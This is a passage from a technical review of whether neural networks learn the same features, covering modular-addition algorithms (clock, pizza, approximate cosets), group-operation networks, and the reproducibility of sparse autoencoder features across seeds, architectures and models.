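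Comparing single neurons can affect the result even more than the threshold does. Two networks can represent the same $k$ independent features, all with equal variance, in different ways. In the first, each feature has its own neuron. In the second, every neuron combines all $k$ features with weights of equal size, and the whole layer is a rotation of the first. The correlation between any neuron in the first network and any neuron in the second is then $1/\sqrt k$ in size. With sixteen features this is 0.25, so no neuron has a match above 0.5. But the networks share every feature by the criterion of *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, which allows a rotation.

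The GPT-2 result is therefore good evidence that most individual neurons do not recur, but it does not measure what share of features do. Gurnee and colleagues interpret it as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a network's behaviour. They suggest repeating the comparison with features from sparse autoencoders, which express each of a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

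### Strong and weak universality

Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, divide the universality hypothesis into two versions. Strong universality holds that the same core features and circuits arise in all networks trained on similar tasks and data with similar techniques. Weak universality holds that common principles govern how networks solve a task, but the features and circuits that implement them may vary with the seed, the architecture and other choices. They conclude that the evidence supports the weak version but not the strong one, and cite experiments on networks that learn group operations, such as modular addition.

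Even the strong version is narrower than the 2020 claim, which covered different tasks. It also depends on what "core" means. If the core features are those that recur, the hypothesis is true by definition, and even the 1.3% of neurons that recur in GPT-2 medium would satisfy it. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to identify the core features first, for example as those whose removal harms performance most, and then check whether they recur.

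The weak version is hard to refute for a similar reason. Any two solutions to a task have something in common if described generally enough, so the hypothesis can be tested only once someone states which principle the solutions share. The shift from raising to lowering token probabilities in GPT-2 is a good candidate for such a principle, because one could measure it in a new model and find it absent.

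### What varies, what recurs and why

The three main sources answer the four questions about a universality claim as follows.

| Question | Li and colleagues | Olah and colleagues | Gurnee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies? | seed | architecture, sometimes the dataset | seed |
| What stays the same? | some units, and small groups that span the same space | curve and high-low frequency detectors | a few per cent of neurons |
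| Under what conditions? | same architecture and photographs | image classifiers trained on photographs | same architecture and text |
| By what mechanism? | none tested | none tested | none tested |

None of these studies identifies a limit in which the agreement should become exact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a hypothesis that does. Under this hypothesis, which they call the universality of learned concepts, all neural systems develop the same concepts and mechanisms at sufficient scale, perhaps only if they share an environment or a task. They do not say how large a system would have to be. The GPT-2 results do not support the hypothesis, since the medium model had a smaller share of universal neurons than the small one. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the measure covers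 only single neurons.

Bereska and Gavves mention two possible mechanisms. Networks may have built-in tendencies towards certain solutions, or the world may contain "natural abstractions", concepts that any system learning about it would tend to adopt. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for something like the second. They say that trained networks' accurate predictions about new data would be a miracle if their representations did not at least roughly correspond to real structure in the world.

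Even so, equally accurate networks can have different features, as the shallow and deep networks for $x^2$ do. Anyone arguing for natural abstractions therefore has to explain why training would favour one set of features over another.

### Concepts that people could learn

Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast learned concepts with what they call the universality of learnable concepts. A network's concepts are learnable, in their sense, if people could understand them given the right explanation, even if people do not already use them. The "strong principle of explanatory optimism" is their name for the conjecture that this holds for everything important to an AI system's behaviour, and they offer no argument for it.

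This is the claim that every important concept in the network has an explanation from which a person could learn it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare it to Turing universality, with the explanation in the role of the program. They write that any Turing machine can simulate any other, but only universal machines can do this. The comparison therefore raises the question of whether human minds are universal in the required sense, and they leave defining that sense to future work.

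As with Turing machines, the claim would be trivial without a restriction on the encoding. One can always "explain" an output by listing every calculation that led to it, but the list wouldn't help anyone understand the network better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore expect an explanation to be human-readable, and its length to grow more slowly than the number of weights.

They state that universality of learned concepts implies universality of learnable ones. This follows if people are among the systems that share the concepts, but concepts shared only by artificial networks might be incomprehensible to us. The converse also fails, because a person could come to understand a feature that formed in only one network.

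## Networks that learn modular addition: one algorithm or several

Judging whether two networks have learned the same thing is easier when people already understand the task, and modular addition is the most studied case. The network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $n-1$ and must output $(a+b) \bmod n$, the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $n$. With $n=12$, this is like adding hours on a clock face, where 10 plus 3 is 1. Small networks trained on only some of the pairs can learn to add every pair correctly, but researchers disagree about whether all these networks do it in the same way.

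### The clock and the pizza

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds numbers with $n=113$. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this method the clock and describe it in three steps. The network first represents each number as a point on a circle,

$$E_a=(\cos wa,\ \sin wa),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi k}{n},$$

where the whole number $k$ is called the frequency. It then adds the two angles, using the identity

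$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb$$

and the matching one for the sine. This requires multiplying a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$, which attention makes possible. Finally, each possible answer $c$ receives the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is correct.

One frequency is enough to find the right answer, but only by a narrow margin. For $n=59$, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answers score 0.994. Trained networks therefore add up the scores from several frequencies. Zhong and colleagues found the frequencies 3, 17 and 44 in one of their networks. With these, the clock formula would give the right answer a score of 3 and the best wrong answers, which are off by 20, a score of 1.94.

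That network did not use the clock, however. Zhong and colleagues had replaced its attention with a constant, so it could only average the two points:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, and these lines divide the disc into slices like a pizza. To get from the direction of the line to the answer, the network has to double an angle. Absolute values are enough for this, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The score becomes

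$$\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor is close to zero when $a$ and $b$ lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Several circles with different frequencies compensate for this weakness. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. When they isolated each circle in turn, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the network's scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

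Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between constant and fully learned. The networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. Some seemed to combine the two methods. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that answered every test pair correctly met the criterion for having embeddings (the points that represent the numbers) that were circular. In others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves.

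### From numbers to permutations

Modular addition is a group, a set with an operation that can always be undone. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, called $S_5$, whose operation is doing one rearrangement after another.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a single method for all finite groups. It uses representations, which assign a matrix $\rho(g)$ to every element $g$ so that $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$. The network would look up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiply them, and give each answer $c$ the score

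$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The score is largest when $c=ab$, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, so the clock is a special case in which each frequency is one representation.

In a network trained on $S_5$, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. One is the sign, which records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other uses four-by-four matrices. Removing the rest of the scores did not increase the network's error. Chughtai and colleagues then trained networks on seven groups, including 50 networks with different seeds on $S_5$. All the networks they analysed appeared to use the method, but the number and choice of representations varied with the seed.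 They took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on $S_5$ but concluded instead that the neurons detect cosets, such as the set of all 24 rearrangements that move the object in place 5 to place 1. ("Grokking" is a network's sudden improvement on unseen examples long after it has memorised its training data.)

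Suppose a neuron tests whether applying a rearrangement $\tau$ and then another, $\sigma$, gives a member of this coset. If $\tau$ moves the object from place 5 to place $m$, and $\sigma$ moves the object in place $m'$ to place 1, the result is in the coset exactly when $m=m'$. The neuron receives $v(m')$ from $\sigma$ and $-v(m)$ from $\tau$, where $v$ takes the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the five places. These add to zero only if $m=m'$. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of places, identify the combined rearrangement.

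A ReLU neuron also outputs zero when the total is negative, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should therefore improve the network. When Stander and colleagues tried this on 128 networks, the average loss fell from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$. Reversing the sign of both inputs to the neurons left accuracy at 100%, but reversing only one reduced it to zero. The matrix method does not predict that the absolute value would help. Stander and colleagues also found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They proved that counting the cosets shared by $ab$ and $c$ produces scores that correlate with the trace, so the pattern of scores does not show which account is correct.

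The two accounts are partly compatible. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, noticed that the four-by-four matrices for $S_5$ permute a set of five evenly spaced vectors. Projecting these vectors onto a fixed direction gives five numbers, which serve as the values of $v$. A neuron built from the representation in this way is constant on each coset.

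Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by writing a program that uses it to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. The program ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their $S_5$ networks and less for the rest. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. The test is demanding because a description loose enough to fit everything would guarantee nothing.

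### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

Modular addition has cosets too. If $q$ divides $n$, the numbers that leave the same remainder on division by $q$ form a coset. By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, if $n$ is a product of factors, no two of which share a divisor greater than 1, the remainders on division by each factor identify a number between 0 and $n-1$. One can therefore add modulo $n$ by adding the remainders for each factor separately. For example, take $n=91=7\times13$. On division by 7, 45 and 56 leave remainders 3 and 0, which add to 3. On division by 13, they leave 6 and 4, which add to 10. The only number from 0 to 90 in both the coset with remainder 3 for 7 and the coset with remainder 10 for 13 is 10, so $45+56$ is 10 modulo 91.

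A neuron can compute with such remainders. For $n=91$, frequency 13 gives $\cos(2\pi a/7)$, which depends only on the remainder when $a$ is divided by 7. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues at first expected networks to implement the theorem exactly whenever $n$ has suitable factors. But the networks often learned only one frequency that shared a factor with $n$, alongside others that shared none, and the neurons for both kinds behaved alike. McCracken and colleagues therefore loosened the hypothesis and introduced approximate cosets.

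Suppose $n=59$, which is prime, and the frequency is 17. Since $17\times7=119$ leaves remainder 1 on division by 59, adding 7 to $a$ moves the point only one fifty-ninth of the way around the circle. The function $\cos(2\pi\cdot17a/59)$ is largest at $a=0$, slightly smaller at 7 and 52 (that is, $-7$), and positive for the 29 numbers within 14 such steps of zero. These numbers form an approximate coset, because the neuron responds to them similarly even though they do not share a remainder. In the proposed algorithm, neurons with several frequencies pick out different approximate cosets that contain the answer, and adding their contributions singles out the answer.

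McCracken and colleagues estimate how many frequencies this takes if the network chooses them at random. With $m$ frequencies the right answer scores $m$. They want it to exceed every other answer by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, and derive the condition

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For $n=113$, $\rho=0.9$ and $\delta=0.1$, the right-hand side is about 5.2, so six frequencies suffice. A modulus ten times larger would require only about two more. The derivation approximates cosines by parabolas, and McCracken and colleagues call it heuristic. The bound is conservative in this example, since six random frequencies have an estimated failure chance of about 1% when it is calculated directly.

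They compared the theory with fully connected networks and with transformers using constant or learned attention, all with one to four layers. In the first layer, almost every neuron's total was close to

$$\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\psi),$$

where the phases $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are constants. The fit improved as the networks became wider. In fully connected networks, sums of such terms also fitted the later layers, while transformers needed terms in $\cos w(a+b)$ as well. Replacing the neurons with these fitted formulas left accuracy at 100% over a large range of training settings. The number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of $n$, for values of $n$ up to several thousand.

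The one exception was fully connected networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learned about $n/2$ frequencies instead of a handful. Adding an embedding or another layer removed the difference, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. They do explain some of the strange curves that Zhong and colleagues found. These appear when a plot pairs embedding components with different frequencies, so the numbers trace a complicated curve even though each component is an ordinary wave.

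### One disc or two algorithms?

The approximate theorem leaves room for clock and pizza as two ways of carrying out the same plan. *On the geometry and topology of representations*, a follow-up by largely the same researchers, makes the stronger claim that the two kinds of network also have the same internal geometry. If the phases $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are equal, a neuron's total can be rewritten as

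$$(\cos wa+\cos wb)\cos\varphi-(\sin wa+\sin wb)\sin\varphi.$$

All neurons with this frequency then depend on the same two numbers, twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, and together trace out a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons depend on four numbers and trace out a torus, the surface of a ring.

The follow-up examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of pizza and clock. Both had the disc. In hundreds of further networks with $n=59$, the phases were about equally well aligned whether attention was constant or learned. The follow-up concludes that the clock, as originally described, does not arise naturally in training. For the two published networks, the results are:

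| Measurement | Constant attention ("pizza") | Learned attention ("clock") |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Embeddings | circles | circles |
| Shape traced by first-layer neurons of one frequency | disc | disc |
| Similarity of the score's response to changes in the two embeddings (maximum 1) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Share of variation in the right answer's score that remains when $a-b$ is fixed | 0.17 | 0.85 |

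The last two rows come from Zhong and colleagues, and the disc alone does not explain why they differ. The networks share a shape in the first layer, but their outputs depend on the inputs in different ways. Whether they use the same algorithm depends on whether "algorithm" refers to the first-layer shape, the way outputs depend on inputs, or both.

The follow-up also trained networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, and these formed a torus. It still counts them as evidence for universality because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. This requirement is weak because the projection reduces four numbers to two and cannot be undone, so it would fail the criterion that one representation must be a rotation of the other. Any shape can also be projected to a single point, so without a limit on which projections are allowed, everything would match,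 as with overly flexible alignment maps.

### Discovery or definition?

A similar worry applies to the theorem about approximate cosets. McCracken and colleagues prove that first-layer neurons of the fitted form are active only on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem. An approximate coset can also be any width, up to the whole set of numbers. Saying that the neurons detect approximate cosets therefore adds no evidence beyond the finding that they are sinusoidal.

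The comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is also loose. In the theorem, one remainder leaves several candidates, and the other is needed to choose between them. In a network trained with prime $n$, a single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, and further frequencies only widen the margin. The best evidence for the comparison is that networks trained with $n=66$ more often used frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

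The sinusoidal form of the neurons, however, is a discovery. If the embedding for $n=59$ were random, the best single frequency would explain only about 10% to 15% of the variance in a neuron's total, but in trained networks it explains nearly all of the variance. The claim that the number of frequencies is logarithmic could also have been false, and it was for one kind of network. But the calculation behind that claim uses only sums of cosines, so it supports the claim that networks combine a few frequencies, whether or not they are described as cosets.

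McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will contain coset circuits or approximate coset circuits. Their experiments cover modular addition, and they rely on Stander and colleagues for permutations. Many groups lie between these two, such as the rotations and reflections of a polygon. A test that could refute the conjecture would have to define the approximate cosets of a new group, including their maximum width, before any networks were trained on it. The prediction would then be that neurons respond to these sets much more consistently than to other sets of the same size, and that replacing the neurons with idealised versions preserves accuracy. If researchers had to change the definition again for each new group, the universality would come from the definition rather than from what the networks learned.

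We still need the more detailed descriptions to predict how a particular network fails. Suppose a clock network uses the frequencies 3, 17 and 44, and someone removes the neurons for 17. The right answer's lead over answers that are off by 20 would shrink from 1.06 to 0.14, so most of the resulting errors should be off by 20. In a pizza network, the weight of each frequency depends on $a-b$, so the most likely error would change from one pair of inputs to the next. Someone who knew only that a network combines a few frequencies could not predict either pattern.

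## Sparse autoencoder features across seeds and models

Researchers who study modular addition can compare a network with known formulas. Nobody has such formulas for a language model, so researchers first need a way to find its features. Single neurons are a poor guide, since only 1.3% of them recurred across the five GPT-2 medium models described earlier. A common alternative is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that takes the activations $h$ from one layer of a trained model and computes

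$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The list $z$ is much longer than $h$, often with tens of thousands of entries. Each entry is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction $\hat h$. These columns form the SAE's dictionary. With the language model held fixed, training reduces the squared error $\|h-\hat h\|^2$ while the function $\sigma$, sometimes with an added penalty, keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. A ReLU SAE uses ReLU for $\sigma$ and penalises the sum of the entries, while a TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest entries.

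If the dictionaries for two models differ, the models may have different features, or the SAEs may have represented similar features differently. Training several SAEs on the same model separates these possibilities, because any differences must then come from the SAEs.

### One model, several dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their seeds differed. Because an SAE's features are in arbitrary order, they paired the features one to one, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction. Each time, they chose the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They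 counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Only 42% of the features for Pythia-160M were shared across seeds. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. The threshold for a match allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, which is a cosine of about 0.7. Chance matches would be much weaker. In Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others would have a cosine of only about 0.15.

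Across nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.87 out of 1 on an automatic test. Its assigned partner in another SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A feature with a clear description therefore may not reappear in another SAE. Overlap between SAEs decreased with dictionary size and increased with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up a model's activations in a useful way but does not provide a complete list of the features the model uses.

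### Unstable features in a stable region

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked what happens to the features that do not reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and $k=64$, and varied only the initial weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to the feature's own was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs. About 52% of the features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs) and 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). These figures are not directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because this matching rule ignores the encoder, and the model and layer also differ.

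Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable features because these were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable features. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

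Individual unstable features did not recur, but the region they occupied did. This can happen, for example, when part of a model's activity varies over a plane. Three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can represent any point in the plane as a sum of at most two of them, with positive strengths, and so can three directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction in the first set is 60 degrees from the nearest one in the second, a cosine of 0.5, so two dictionaries made of these sets share no features under the 0.7 rule even though they cover the same plane.

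Gerasimov and colleagues tested this mechanism on artificial data in 32 dimensions, where each data point was the sum of eight features. Of the 100 features, 80 had general directions and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, while the features learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They showed that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but acknowledge that it may not explain all of those in a real model.

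In GPT-2 the region is much larger than a plane. The unstable features have an effective dimension of roughly 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a direction's squared length on average, so overlap alone would be weak evidence. But the main directions from one SAE accounted for a second SAE's unstable features nearly as well as the second SAE's own main directions did, even when the comparison used only a few of them. A linear classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one SAE worked about as well on others.

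As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared, although automatic descriptions of features could still score highly. The trained model's stable features therefore depend on something it learned, not only on the SAE method.

The proportion of stable features also depends on the type of SAE. Fewer than 1% of features in the ReLU SAEs were unstable and 76% to 81% were stable, but these SAEs explained only 83% to 86% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the main TopK SAE. Greater stability does not prove that the ReLU features are closer to the features the model itself uses, because a method could produce the same features every time as a result of its own biases.

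### More training data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They used the matching rule of Paulo and Belrose. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, the shares of matched features were:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
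| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token. Reconstruction was close to the reference even with 5 million tokens, so two SAEs can reconstruct activations about equally well with largely different features.

This experiment varies the amount of data, not the seed. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries, such as number 2,782. That would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so they probably started from the same ones. If so, agreement would have to approach 100% as the smaller dataset approached the full one, and the percentages would be weak evidence about agreement between seeds.

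Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data makes the features converge under certain conditions, one of which is that the training objective has only one best set of features, apart from their order. The experiments with different seeds give reason to doubt that this condition holds. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, which suggests that more data reduces the dependence on the seed but does not remove it.

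### Four standards of sameness

Comparing features between two models is harder still, because the same direction may not mean the same thing in both models' activations. Researchers use several standards for matching features, listed here from strictest to loosest in practice.

| Standard | What must agree | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same neuron | Each neuron responds to the same inputs as its counterpart | The order of the neurons |
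| Same direction after rotation | One rotation aligns every feature with its counterpart | Which neurons represent a feature |
| Same subspace | The features together span the same region | The individual directions |
| Same pairwise similarities | Features that are close in one model are close in the other | The exact angles |

Suppose two models each have two neurons and represent both commas and digits. In the first model, the direction for commas is $(1, 0)$ and the direction for digits is $(0.6, 0.8)$. In the second, the direction for commas is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the direction for digits is $(-0.28, 0.96)$. The models fail the first standard because the first has a neuron that responds only to digits, while both neurons in the second respond to both commas and digits. Comparing the raw directions would also be misleading, since $(0.6, 0.8)$ represents digits in one model and commas in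 the other. But rotating the first model's directions by 53 degrees turns them into the second model's, so the models pass the second standard.

If the second model's direction for digits were $(0, 1)$, the cosine between the two features would be 0.8 in that model and 0.6 in the first. Rotations preserve cosines, so no rotation could align both features. The models would still meet the third standard, because each pair of directions spans the whole plane.

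For the fourth standard, researchers usually compare only the order of the similarities. Suppose three features have pairwise cosines of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one model and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in another. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is perfect, but no rotation aligns the features. If the cosines had to match exactly, a rotation (possibly with a reflection) could always align them, and the fourth standard would be as strict as the second. Passing one standard does not guarantee passing the next, because two dictionaries can span the same subspace with different angles between their features.

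### Across seeds, architectures and sizes

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* applies the second standard to nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds. An SAE trained on one model failed on the others. In most layers its explained variance was negative, meaning it did worse than always predicting the average activation. After a single rotation, fitted to one batch of activations, it explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

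However, reconstruction is a weak test of shared features. In a smaller model from the same paper, an SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. The rotation may therefore have aligned only the overall shape of the two sets of activations. A better test is whether individual features are active on the same tokens. In the Pythia models, the average correlation rose from nearly zero before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer, which is still far from a complete match.

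Another result in the paper is hard to reconcile with its main claim. The paper reports that the rotations between models look completely random, but also that the SAEs' decoder directions match across models with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 before any rotation. After a random rotation, the best matches should have cosines below 0.2. One possible explanation for the high values is that the SAEs started from the same weights and changed little in training.

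In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared when features are active, which, unlike aligning directions, requires no common coordinates. They studied two models trained on the same text: Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, which replaces attention with a running state that it updates at each token. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over a million tokens. They then repeated the search on pairs of systems that were progressively more alike.

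| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same model | 0.806 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model with another seed | 0.725 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random SAEs | below 0.2 |

Changing only the SAEs' seed lowers the correlation from 1 by 0.194. Changing the model's seed as well lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by a further 0.044. About three fifths of the total drop therefore comes from changing the SAEs' seed alone. The effect of architecture may be slightly larger than 0.044, because Mamba has twice as many layers and therefore more candidates for each match.

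The average best correlation between neurons in Pythia and Mamba was only 0.291, against 0.078 for a random baseline. The SAE features agreed much more closely than the neurons. They also tended to match at similar relative depths, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers usually had its best match near layer 8 of Mamba's 24. Wang and colleagues found a similar circuit for continuing repeated sequences in both architectures, except that Mamba often writes information about a token into its running state one position later. They caution that a higher correlation does not always mean a closer match in meaning, because correlation also depends on how complex the feature is.

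In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared the relations between features in different models, for example Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They paired the features whose activations correlated most strongly, then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, shared no keyword among the tokens that activated them most, or reused a feature. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

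They scored the remaining decoder directions in two ways. The first measure, SVCCA, keeps the main directions in each set and finds linear combinations of them that correlate as strongly as possible between the models. This is a looser version of the subspace standard because it allows stretching as well as rotation. For layer 11 of the smaller model and layer 21 of the larger one, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. The second measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), lists the distances between all pairs of features in each model and calculates the rank correlation of the two lists. The correlation was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairings, but the ranking of distances in one model still accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other's.

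Some groups of related features agreed more closely. Between Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, 24 features for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 when the pairs were shuffled. These scores cannot show that entire dictionaries match, because the features were selected for responding to the same words. Lan and colleagues claim only that the dictionaries contain similar regions.

### One dictionary for several models

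When SAEs are trained separately on different models, some of the differences between their features come from the SAEs rather than the models. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, therefore trained one dictionary on four models at once, using versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 with about a billion weights each. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each dictionary entry is meant to represent the same feature in all four. For each piece of text, the method rescales the models' feature strengths, adds them up and keeps the 128 features with the highest totals. Half the time, one randomly chosen model determines the selection instead. The dictionary is trained to reconstruct each model's activations both from that model's own feature strengths and from those of each other model.

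When each model selected its features alone, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. Its feature activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as those of features from separate SAEs that were paired after training. On an average token, all four models shared 59 of their 128 selected features.

In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) instead translate every model's activations into a common 3,072-dimensional space, where a single SAE can serve all the models. Training pulls activations for the same text together in this space and pushes those for different texts apart. Kim and colleagues first screened the models for compatibility by fitting a linear map from each candidate's activations to those of Llama-3.2-3B and testing whether it could pick out the matching text from 4,096 new ones. The accepted models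 succeeded at least 90% of the time and the rejected ones at most 5%, with none near the 50% cut-off. The common space is therefore evidence about models already known to be compatible. The rejected candidates count against the idea that all language models share one linear geometry.

### Finding agreement or imposing it

Joint training imposes some agreement between models. If one selection of features applies to all the models, a selected feature becomes active in all of them together, whatever it represents in each. This can reverse a comparison between methods. When Ognev and colleagues compared SharedSAE with SPARC, an earlier shared dictionary, SPARC's features correlated more strongly under joint selection but less strongly when features were selected separately for each model.

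Ognev and colleagues used three criteria for a shared feature: it is active on the same tokens in each model, its strengths are correlated across models, and it has the same meaning in each. They acknowledge that training also optimises the first two. They did not train for the third, and found that descriptions written for one model often fitted the others. But such descriptions mostly state when a feature is active, so if a feature is active on the same tokens in every model, its description will transfer almost automatically.

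Training can create only limited agreement, though, because each encoder is a linear map followed by a simple threshold and can use only information that is easily available in the model's activations. Ognev and colleagues also trained the dictionary on three models, froze it, and fitted only a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. In all four versions of this test, the fourth model's reconstruction was within about 3% of its own SAE's.

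The results for different seeds suggest that joint training partly finds structure the models share and partly creates the agreement itself. One model allows many dictionaries of nearly equal quality, and joint training can pick those that agree across models. In the example of the plane, it could give two models the same three directions with little or no loss of quality for either. The models would share the plane, but their agreement on those three directions would come from the training method.

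A stronger test is whether a feature has the same role in each model, because joint training does not optimise for this. Ognev and colleagues scored how well each feature reflects the input and how strongly it affects the output. They found average correlations between models of 0.52 and 0.48 for these scores, which they call partial alignment. Replacing one of the models with a copy that has random weights would measure the training method's contribution more directly. The copy would have learned nothing, so any remaining agreement would have to come from the method and the shared text.

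## Similarity of whole representations across models and brains

One can also compare two models without identifying any features, by checking whether inputs that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) describe a representation by its kernel, which lists how similar a model's activations are for each pair of inputs, like the similarity matrix $\Phi$ described earlier for wide networks. Each kernel contains only comparisons within one model, so a language model's kernel can be compared with a vision model's. If the two kernels agree, the words "apple" and "orange" are about as similar in the language model as photographs of the two fruits are in the vision model.

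The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that neural networks with different training objectives and different kinds of data are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and texts as shadows of the same world. Under this hypothesis, almost everything about the networks can vary, including whether they learn from pictures or words, and only the kernel stays the same. Unlike the 2020 claim about features and circuits, the hypothesis specifies a limit, in which models become larger and their data and tasks more diverse. The main proposed mechanism is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.

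### Counting shared neighbours

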